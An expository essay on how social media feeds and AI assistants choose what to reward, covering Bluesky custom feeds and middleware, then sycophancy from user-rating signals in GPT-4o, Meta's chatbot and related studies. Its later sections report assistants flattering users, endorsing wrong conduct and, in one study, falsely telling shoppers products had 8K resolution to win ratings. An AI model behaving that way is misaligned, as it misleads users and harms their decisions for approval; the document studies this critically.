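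The classifiers used in these experiments depend on political judgments. One of the eight attitudes that counted against a post on X was opposition to bipartisanship, which is a legitimate position for someone who thinks the other party's policies are unjust. Piccardi and colleagues required a post to express four of the eight attitudes, so this one alone would not have been enough, but someone still had to choose the list and the threshold. The Challenge demoted moral outrage, which campaigners against real abuses often express. A bridging system that counts approval avoids some of these judgments but requires others, such as which groups have to agree. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that it could favour mainstream opinions over those of minorities.

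It is also unclear how much society gains when partisans dislike each other less. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether affective polarization leads people to support political violence or undemocratic behaviour. Their own experiment reduced affective polarization without measurably changing support for violence. Warmer ratings of the other party are therefore weak evidence that a feed change helps prevent violence.

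Stray, Iyer and Puig Larrauri (2023), in *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*, recommend drawing up clear guidelines for platforms in public to give the decision wider legitimacy. Public guidelines would make a company's choices easier to challenge, but the parties would probably fight over what counts as hostile.

Some rankings need fewer such judgments. The Bluesky experiment described by Northwestern University recruited 2,000 American partisans. One of its algorithms was designed to make the feed reflect the platform's overall conversation instead of its most extreme accounts. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* explains that this algorithm neither moderated controversial posts nor selected for a range of political views. People saw less contentious content than with an engagement-based ranking and still had a positive experience.

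Users might not choose less hostility. In the Twitter audit by Milli's team, posts attacking users' political opponents were almost as common in a feed built from the users' own answers as in the engagement feed. A platform that demoted all hostile posts by default would overrule some of its users, unless it let them choose another ranking.

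## Letting users choose the ranking: middleware and Bluesky's custom feeds

Most large platforms offer at most two rankings, the company's own and a chronological one. Middleware, third-party software that ranks or filters a platform's posts for anyone who chooses it, would offer many more. The platform would still store the posts and run the app. Someone who wanted less political hostility could pick a ranking that demotes it, without the platform having to impose that ranking on everyone else.

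### From protocols to middleware

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, made an early case for this in *Protocols, Not Platforms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2019. He compared social media with email, where a person who dislikes Gmail can switch providers and still write to Gmail users. This works because all email providers follow the same open protocols, which are technical rules that anyone may use. Leaving Facebook, by contrast, means losing touch with the people there. If social networks also ran on open protocols, rival companies could offer their own filters and interfaces for the same posts, and users could switch between them.

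He admitted that earlier protocols had done badly as businesses. Running a server for Usenet, a discussion network similar to Reddit, was never particularly profitable, and companies that controlled their own platforms could invest more in improving them. But in December 2019 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, cited the essay when he announced an independent team called Bluesky to explore turning Twitter into a protocol, as Masnick (2019) reported in Reason.

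A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama published its proposal for middleware in November 2020. Fukuyama told ProMarket (2020) that the group's concern was political. In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), he argued that a few companies could amplify or silence voices on a scale that changes political outcomes. He thought breaking up the companies, regulating content, making data portable and tightening privacy law would each be inadequate, and wanted competing middleware companies to take over curating content.

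### Objections and replies

Middleware needs access to the posts it ranks, and many of those posts belong to other people. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who supports middleware, asks whether a company she has chosen to rank her feed should be able to see breastfeeding pictures that her cousin shares with a limited list of friends. Fukuyama's group said no. That protects the cousin, but it would leave middleware with little to rank on Facebook. In data Keller cites, the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 had public posts. On Twitter, only about 13% of posts were private. In a reply with the same main title, Fukuyama (2021) accepted that this was a particular problem for Facebook.

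Funding is another difficulty. Keller recalls the Internet Content Rating Association, which hoped in the early 2000s that trusted organisations would publish lists of websites to block or allow, so that a parent could use a church's list, for example. The organisations never took part, because judging so many sites was hard, thankless and unpaid. Fukuyama's group wanted regulation that would force platforms to share advertising revenue with middleware companies. By 2021 it had also given those companies a smaller role in its proposal. Platforms would still remove pornography and graphic violence, while middleware would add lighter services such as credibility ratings for news sources.

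Other critics argued that middleware would not stop toxic content and might intensify it, since people could choose feeds that flatter their own side. Fukuyama replied that free speech rules out eliminating such content and that the proper target is large platforms' power to amplify it. He conceded that middleware might deepen polarization for some people. His reply explains why nobody should stop users from sorting themselves into like-minded groups, but it gives no reason to expect that they won't. The Twitter audit by Milli's team gives the critics some support, because feeds built from people's own survey answers contained fewer posts by their political opponents.

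Many people may also not want to choose. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any control over ranking beyond following accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2022 research on Twitter that put the share of users who had opted out of the algorithmic feed at 1% to 10%. Companies can get more people to use controls by introducing them at sign-up, prompting people to use them, or attaching them to every post. One platform increased participation as much as tenfold. Middleware could reduce the effort, because users would pick a ready-made ranking instead of adjusting many settings, but they would still have to know that the choice exists.

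### How a custom feed works

Bluesky became a separate social network, similar in format to X, and introduced custom feeds in 2023. Anyone can write the ranking for a custom feed, and anyone else can subscribe to it. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, call this the first large-scale example of middleware for recommending posts.

AT Protocol's developer documentation, *Custom Feeds*, describes how a custom feed works. The builder runs a server that receives the "firehose", a public stream of everything people publish on the network, including posts, likes and reposts. The server stores whatever the builder thinks useful, and most feeds can delete anything older than 48 hours. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky looks up the server's address in a public record and sends it a request with the user's digital signature, which identifies the user.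 The server returns a ranked list of post identifiers. Bluesky then adds the text, authors and like counts and sends the finished feed to the user's app.

The builder can have the server make the list in any way they choose. The server could rank posts with a language model or return the same ten posts to everybody. The builder's costs also stay down because the server handles identifiers and Bluesky delivers the posts.

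Bluesky largely avoids Keller's problem with friends' data because posts, likes and follows are public. Facebook could not avoid it the same way, because much of what people share there is private.

The data available to people who build custom feeds has been changing. Builders could always tell that a user had liked a post and opened their feed at about the same time, but they couldn't tell whether the user had found the post there. Bluesky's own recommendation feed, Discover, could draw on clicks and views. One builder told Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky now sends outside builders the same detailed interaction data it uses for Discover, which "allows us to do real recommendation work." Zhou and colleagues still think Discover has the advantage. A developer of feed-building tools disliked the change, fearing that more companies would learn what people do and use that information for personalised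 advertising.

Outside builders can therefore rank by likes quite easily, but they have had much less information about what people read without reacting. Ranking by survey answers is harder still. Bluesky tells builders when users press "show more like this" or "show less like this", which comes close to an item-level survey, but builders can't question their readers directly through the feed. Instead, they ask for comments under a pinned post, or use direct messages, chat groups and feedback forms. The people who reply select themselves, so builders lose the main advantage a platform gets from surveying a random sample.

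### How many people use them

In data gathered from January 2026, Zhou and colleagues found 88,302 working feeds by 41,955 creators. Quelle and Bovet's *Bluesky* (2024) had counted 39,639 feeds less than two years earlier. Most have almost no audience. Outsiders can't see who has subscribed to a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the users who had liked it. About 44% of the feeds had no likes at all. The rest were distributed as follows:

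| Likes | Share of feeds with at least one like |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 77.0% |
| 11 to 100 | 20.2% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 2.5% |
| More than 1,000 (121 feeds) | 0.2% |

Zhou and colleagues also report that 78.8% of feeds had no active consumers, meaning that nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its recent posts (up to 500). This definition misses people who only read or who subscribe to a feed without liking it. Likes can understate use even for large feeds. The most-liked feed in the data had 50,757 likes, while the For You feed had about 72,000 users a day in April 2026, according to *Serving the For You Feed* by its anonymous builder, Spacecowboy.

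For You had become Bluesky's most-liked custom feed by September. In April it reached at most about 7% of Bluesky's daily users, since about a million people like something on the app each day and others use it without liking anything. Other custom feeds add to that. Graze, a company whose tools host thousands of them, says it delivered 24.5 billion posts in a year, or about 67 million a day, although people will not have read all of them. Custom feeds clearly get substantial use, but Bluesky's own feeds probably still account for most reading.

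Bluesky's design encourages this. Feed creators complained to Zhou and colleagues that new users don't learn that custom feeds exist, and that the app's list of popular feeds had hardly changed in two years. One creator had sent thousands of messages to recruit readers. Perez (2026) reported in *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap* that Bluesky's plans for the year emphasised improving Discover. A better Discover would help the many people who never choose a feed, but it would also make it harder for outside builders to compete.

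### What the feeds rank by

Most custom feeds are much simpler than the rankings middleware's supporters imagined, which would express different values. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators, and 23 of them selected posts by keyword, sometimes along with a list of approved accounts. Their feeds covered subjects such as art, board games, science and news. Subscribers choose a subject or a community more than a way of judging which posts are worth reading.

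Some creators tried other principles. One art feed shows only accounts with fewer than a certain number of followers, so that newcomers get attention. Another lets readers add a post by replying to it with a particular word. None of the 24 is described as ranking by survey answers or by approval from opposing groups.

Researchers have built more ambitious custom feeds. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a personalised feed that takes posts from the people a user follows and shows those about research papers. Its server works out each user's list in advance and updates it at regular intervals. Readers choose the feed to keep up with their field, so it doesn't have to infer that purpose from everything else they click on. It depends on people choosing it for themselves, whereas the Northwestern experiment on political content, which also used Bluesky, recruited participants for a study.

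For You is closer to what large platforms do. The server that Spacecowboy built finds people whose likes overlap with the user's and recommends other posts that those people have recently liked. This is engagement ranking, but it relies on likes, which are deliberate, rather than on time spent looking.

Spacecowboy tests changes by checking whether people ask for more or fewer similar posts. In one A/B test that ran for over a month, "show more" presses rose from 41,425 to 43,795 and "show less" presses fell from 169,848 to 160,938. Readers pressed "show less" about four times as often as "show more", so most of the feedback was negative. But the test shows that a hobbyist can judge a ranking by what people ask for instead of how long they stay.

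### Who pays for them

For You is also cheap to run, at about $30 a month, mostly for electricity, or roughly 0.04 cents per daily user. It runs on a gaming computer in its builder's living room, and Spacecowboy estimates that with simpler calculations the same machine could serve everyone active on Bluesky. The cost covers choosing and ordering posts, but not storing them, moderating them on the scale of a large platform, or paying the builder, who refuses donations and wants to keep the feed as a hobby.

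The companies and volunteers who host other people's feeds have larger bills. One tool developer told Zhou and colleagues that about 150 sponsors and a single $1,000 grant from Bluesky had covered most of the server costs until growth around the US elections made the service too expensive. SkyFeed, which hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024, announced in March 2026 that it was struggling, and three weeks later it began raising money jointly with two competitors. Graze (2025) instead raised $1 million from investors including Betaworks and Salesforce Ventures.

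Graze also runs a market for advertisements inside feeds. The creator of one of Bluesky's largest news feeds estimated that it earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year from advertisements, which made up about 2% of its posts. The creator gave away around half of that money. If one of the largest feeds earns so little, advertising won't support many feed builders at Bluesky's present size. Several creators also objected to profiting from other people's posts. One pointed out that a feed based on a few hashtags is easy to copy without the advertisements.

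Fukuyama's group had expected regulators to make platforms share their revenue. The people who build Bluesky's custom feeds mostly rely on their own enthusiasm instead. That has produced many feeds, but it means readers can't be sure a feed will still be there next year.

### Describing a feed in plain words

Keywords can select posts about football but can't easily pick out calm, factual ones. Language models can judge such qualities, so a user could in principle describe an ideal feed in a sentence or two. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that people find it difficult to write such a description because they don't foresee the decisions involved.

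Researchers asked 400 Americans who used X to describe a feed they would like. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, the topics it should cover, and qualities such as tone. The other half received written advice on what to consider and revised their descriptions themselves. When one participant asked for news about "my community", the model asked which region that meant. Another asked for sports news without naming any sports, and the first feed was mostly about soccer.

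A language model used each description to rank posts from a collection of 20,000 on Bluesky. It first removed irrelevant posts and then rated the rest for quality. When the researchers had combined the two steps, posts on unwanted subjects could still score well for having the right tone. Participants saw the top 20 posts from their first and second descriptions side by side, in random order:

| Method for the second description | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
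|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The interview clearly helped, while written advice made no reliable difference. People also liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in their first feeds, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. The interviewed people rated posts from their first feeds lower than the other group did, perhaps because the questions had made them more demanding. This may account for part of the interview's advantage.

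Participants compared the interview version with a feed from their own first attempt, not with X's ranking or Discover, so the 48% doesn't measure how many users would give up their present feed. They also judged a fixed set of posts in one sitting, with no pictures and no posts from friends. Some who preferred the first feed called the interview version repetitive. Others had asked for so many qualities that few suitable posts were left. One person who wanted Star Wars posts got fewer of them after the interview because the extra requirements had diluted the main one.

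### Sliders for values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* tried settings instead of sentences. Each of 19 values, such as caring, tradition or achievement, had a slider running from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A language model rated how strongly each post on the user's X feed expressed every value, from 0 to 6, and the system calculated

Score = (slider 1 × strength of value 1) + (slider 2 × strength of value 2) + …

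If someone sets the weight for caring to 1 and the weight for achievement to −0.5, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for achievement gets 4 − 1 = 3. A post that scores 5 for caring and 6 for achievement gets 5 − 3 = 2, so it ranks lower even though it expresses more caring.

The researchers tested whether people could tell the resulting feed from X's own ranking, where random guessing would be right half the time. In the first experiment, each feed promoted a single value that the participant held strongly, and the 141 participants picked the right feed 76.1% of the time. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who moved more were right 61.5% of the time. Assuming people guessed whenever they didn't recognise a feed, they recognised about 52% of the feeds in the first experiment, but only 23% of the feeds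 for which they had moved more than one slider in the second.

So people can use one or two such controls with some understanding, but if they are offered all 19, some will make no difference they can see. The study also didn't ask which feed people would rather use, and they may recognise a feed without enjoying it. Their settings correlated only moderately with the personal values they had reported in a questionnaire (0.39 on average), so a platform that set the sliders from a questionnaire like this would often get them wrong.

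### Controls from the platforms themselves

Threads, Meta's rival to X, lets people make feeds from keywords and selected profiles and pin up to 128 of them, according to EMARKETER's *Threads launches custom feeds, seeking boost amid Bluesky gains*. It offers these alongside its default "For You" feed. They resemble the keyword feeds that dominate on Bluesky, but the tool isn't middleware, because Meta supplies it and can change or withdraw it. Bluesky's team is also testing an AI-assisted tool for building feeds, which was still separate from the main app in September 2026.

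Demand may stay low even if the tools become easier to use. Some participants in the 2023 workshop hoped that an AI assistant would get more people to state what they want, since no fixed menu can cover everyone's wishes. Others doubted that users who ignore a button would write whole sentences. Popowski and colleagues paid people $11 to spend about 40 minutes describing and judging feeds, so their results show what an interview can do for people who complete it, but not how many would start one without being paid.

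### Is choosing a ranker a stated preference?

Choosing a feed is partly a stated preference and partly a revealed one. As in a survey, people can consider the feed as a whole, including its purpose and balance. But the choice also has consequences, because they then have to read the result. It is probably better evidence of what someone wants than their leaving a default unchanged, especially when, as with hidden like counts, few people switch to a setting that many more would accept as the default.

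Choosing a feed lets users decide who ranks their posts, but the ranker can still use any signal. People who subscribe to For You have chosen a feed that infers their tastes from what they like, and Graze wants every feed builder to be able to offer something similar. These subscriptions suggest that some users object less to engagement ranking itself than to having no say in it, or to the particular actions that large platforms reward. Adam Wiggins, who trained a feed on his own past likes, learned that many of them were social gestures towards friends and didn't reliably reflect what he wanted to read. He also came to understand why big platforms rely so heavily on past behaviour.

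There is little evidence on whether people keep using the feeds they choose. A like for a feed stays on record after the person stops opening it, so the counts by Zhou and colleagues can't show who left. For You's server receives about 22 requests a day from the average user, which suggests fairly heavy use, but the daily total could stay steady even if users were constantly leaving and being replaced. Builders could find out from their own servers, for example by measuring what share of January's readers were still opening the feed in June. Comparing that with the same share for Discover would show whether people stay longer with a feed they chose than with the default.

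A feed's creator can also change what it shows after people have started using it. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could buy a popular feed and use it to promote an agenda without telling its subscribers. Publishing each feed's exact rules would make such changes visible, but spammers could then see which keywords to use. Zhou and colleagues suggest showing readers examples of the posts a feed promotes and suppresses, so they can check whether it has changed since they chose it.

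## User ratings, return visits and well-being as signals for AI assistants

A feed selects from posts that people have written, but an AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes the text itself. Its developers still have to decide which reactions to reward. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, its developers have it write answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning, and the scores are called reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow its written rules, and whether users like them. The weights on these signals work much like the weights in a ranking formula.

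Giving a signal the wrong weight can do more damage in an assistant than in a feed. If Facebook gives comments too much weight, existing quarrels move up the feed, and publishers take a while to start writing posts that provoke new ones. An assistant writes its own responses, and reinforcement learning adapts it to a faulty reward before any user sees the result.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

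On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that when someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential."

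ChatGPT's users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it used such feedback in training and that in this update it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a more specific account in May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs data. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

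An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, but the candid answer has a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up and the flattering one 0.9. If the total reward is the primary score plus w times the chance of a thumbs-up, the flattering answer wins once w exceeds 0.5. In a feed, this would swap the order of two items, whereas a model trained on this reward gradually stops writing the candid answer.

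The evidence that thumbs data caused the problem is good but incomplete. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said each change had looked beneficial on its own, and thought ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made sycophancy worse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that OpenAI's teams traced the fault to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a test that removed only the thumbs signal and kept the other changes.

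### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, with good results, in A/B tests that track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers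 went with the favourable numbers rather than the subjective impressions of the testers and the tone team.

Those numbers were a weaker check than they seemed, because the company had trained the model to earn approval and then tested whether users approved. Meta similarly judged its video survey model by answers to the same question whose answers it had been trained to predict.

Many users complained as soon as the update came out. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The complaints came from the most vocal users and don't show that the average user disliked the update. The A/B tests suggest the opposite, so OpenAI may have withdrawn a version that most people would have rated highly.

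A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but like a click, it comes before the user knows how the advice will turn out. When an assistant flatters a user, that same user rates the response. Because users choose when to rate, thumbs data resemble likes on a post more than a survey of randomly selected users.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned an early trial for users willing to give feedback. At Facebook in 2020, by contrast, a poor result on a metric could block a repair that staff thought beneficial.

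The rollback was only a partial remedy. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company wanted to keep. But that version was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic.

### Return visits as a launch measure

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product, which was controversial among staff who cared more about research. By April 2025, the share of users returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for judging updates.

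On feeds, return visits are considered a better signal than clicks, but the GPT-4o update is a counterexample for assistants, because OpenAI's own testers distrusted the version that brought people back most. Facebook's first "bad for the world" model reduced objectionable content but also reduced visits. Relying on return visits is riskier with an assistant in one respect, since a sycophantic answer can praise the user's own plans, which few posts in a feed could do.

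Average return rates can also hide serious harm to a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how often ChatGPT caused the crisis. From a later sample of conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given period, which would be 70 people in an A/B test of 100,000. If all 70 stopped using ChatGPT, the return rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Some of the people in the reported cases used ChatGPT for hours every day, so they would not have lowered the return rate during that time.

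### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published a more detailed experiment with users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for the Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emojis that people can leave on an answer. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. Meta's video researchers favoured one survey question over others for the same reason. New users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. If 20% of new users were normally active that week, 8% higher odds would correspond to 21.3%.

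People leave hearts on about 0.1% of a chatbot's answers. Researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get one, then used it to train three versions of the chatbot. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. If the version with a weight of 0 received 100 hearts per 100,000 answers, the other two would receive about 110 and 128.

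The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model also learned to end its answers with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they close a conversation. This resembles engagement bait on Facebook, except that publishers there had to work out which posts earned points, while here the behavior emerged from training without any writer intending it. The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals of harmful requests, because people seldom like being refused. Filtering the data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety signal to counteract this.

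Helpfulness and safety scores both fell in the two versions trained on hearts, although Han and colleagues summarise the result as up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The version that gained 28% lost the most helpfulness. The middle version lost much less, so a small weight on user reactions may be defensible if other signals are strong enough to limit its effect.

Meta could predict very accurately whether a new version of its chatbot would earn more hearts. Across ten earlier versions, the prediction model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Survey models for feeds reach about 0.2, but they predict individual answers, whereas averaging over 10,000 prompts cancels out most individual errors. However, a heart mostly measures whether the tone was pleasant.

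### Flattery scores well and makes people less willing to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured both how people rate flattering answers and how those answers affect them. They first compared 11 models with human advisers on questions about personal conduct, and report that the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% figure appears to mean percentage points, because the human rate was zero in one of the three sets of questions, and a percentage increase can't be calculated from zero. That set consisted of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

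In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Half had a chatbot that endorsed their actions, at about the rate of commercial models, and half had one that did not. They then answered questions on seven-point scales:

| Measure | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.81 to 1.26 |
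| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.75 to −0.22 |
| Rating of the answers' quality | +0.46 | 0.27 to 0.66 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.61 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

A developer who looked only at the last two rows would release the sycophantic model. Participants often called it "objective" or "fair", which helps to explain why they didn't rate it lower for flattery, because people who don't recognise flattery have no reason to penalise it. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not make it less influential.

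The harm is harder to establish than the preference. Nobody knows who was at fault in the participants' real conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in disputes in which outsiders had judged them to be wrong. The researchers compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism that made people more conciliatory. They measured intentions, including the intention to return, after a single conversation.

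Readers in the Twitter audit similarly wanted many of the posts that attacked their political opponents. But those posts were public, so the opponents could answer them. When a user privately asks an assistant for advice about a quarrel, the other person doesn't see or rate the advice.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with a moderate or severe risk of leading them to false beliefs, to value judgments that were not their own, or to actions that went against their values. This comparison covered more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated. Severe examples were rare. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common kind, which risked false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. Two of the four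 researchers work at Anthropic.

Ratings were mixed when harm had visibly happened. Exchanges scored well below average when users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". This result is partly circular, because the researchers identified these exchanges by signs such as regret, and people who regret something are likely to rate it badly. But exchanges in which users had adopted a false belief and acted on it scored above average, and most of those users still held the belief. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, and users who give ratings may not be typical.

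Developers usually train assistants using a preference model, which is itself trained on many comparisons between answers, rather than raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite problematic answers, then selected the answer the preference model scored highest from larger and larger samples. If the model had penalised answers that took over the user's judgment, these would have become less common among the selected answers as the samples grew, but their share hardly changed. The preference model therefore did not favour such answers, as the raw ratings appeared to, but it did not penalise them either.

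### Asking after the consequences are known

The users' regret suggests asking for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version that doesn't require waiting, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Evaluators usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends. In this method, they first see a simulation of what the user would do next and what would happen as a result.

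The main test used a shopping assistant. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution and must choose among three whose features are shown only to the chatbot. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. The score for a suitable purchase is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,000 scores 0.8.

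A chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to tell customers that televisions had 8K resolution when they did not. Such claims raise ratings because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, which the chatbot can influence. It can't influence the simulated outcome in the same way, as long as the simulation takes the product's features from the true list rather than from the conversation. Liang and colleagues argue that this removes the incentive to mislead even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

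They then tried both chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary A/B test would show only the first row, which gives no reason to prefer either chatbot. But customers of the first chatbot would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

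The study is limited evidence about commercial assistants because it used small open models, its participants were not spending their own money on real televisions, and both chatbots were trained with a language model as the evaluator instead of people. A product also either meets a requirement or does not, whereas applying the method to a quarrel between friends would require the simulation to predict how the friend would react to an apology. Training on shopping slightly improved the score on a separate test of sycophancy, from 0.685 to 0.667, where lower is better.

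YouTube's question about videos from the past week is the nearest equivalent on a feed, since it gives viewers time to reconsider. The delay is more useful for rating an assistant, because the value of a video lies mostly in watching it, while advice often leads to a purchase, a message or a decision whose result the user learns later. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it did not explain in either of its accounts how it would measure that.

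### Well-being over weeks and months

Well-being measures benefit more directly than any rating. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tracked the well-being of 981 people. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's own choice).

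People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting levels. But the trial did not randomise how long people used ChatGPT, so those whose month was going badly may have talked to it more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues say this could reflect holidays or the season.

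A trial by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute separated the effects of a chatbot's manner from those of the user's habits. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made a Llama model warmer or colder by a controlled amount by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern in its internal activity. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of the model and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks.

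After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because they had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. A developer who collected ratings only at the start would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold. Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and were more interested in seeking AI companionship in future.

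Warmth had no detectable effect on users' mental health. Its effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), and its effect on loneliness and social connection was also statistically insignificant. As with Facebook's surveys after its 2018 ranking change, the result rules out a large average effect but not a small one.

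People still preferred the warm versions after four weeks, though by less, so later ratings alone would not have solved the developer's problem. Moderate warmth was the most appealing and produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat cooler than that level, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. If developers follow users' ratings, they will probably keep making models warmer.

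Longer-term evidence comes from companion products, which are designed for relationships rather than tasks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the study links to less contact with other people. The design can't rule out that people who were losing friends relied more on the chatbot. Almost two-thirds of the original group also did not answer the second survey, although the study applied a statistical correction for this.

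All three studies measured well-being without training on it. As with feeds, a developer can't tell from a score for a whole month which answers to reward. Han and colleagues make a similar point about retention, that signals that are very long-term or unrelated to particular answers are much harder to model. Well-being is more practical for testing a finished model. Assistants have one advantage over feeds here, because a developer can change the manner of every answer a person receives, as Kirk and colleagues did, while a new ranking still shows people many of the same posts.

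### Approval from people who disagree

Bridging is harder to apply to an assistant, because a private answer normally has one reader and nobody with opposing views rates it. Developers have to create that wider audience, as Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind did for the Habermas Machine, a system they described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements for the whole group, a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

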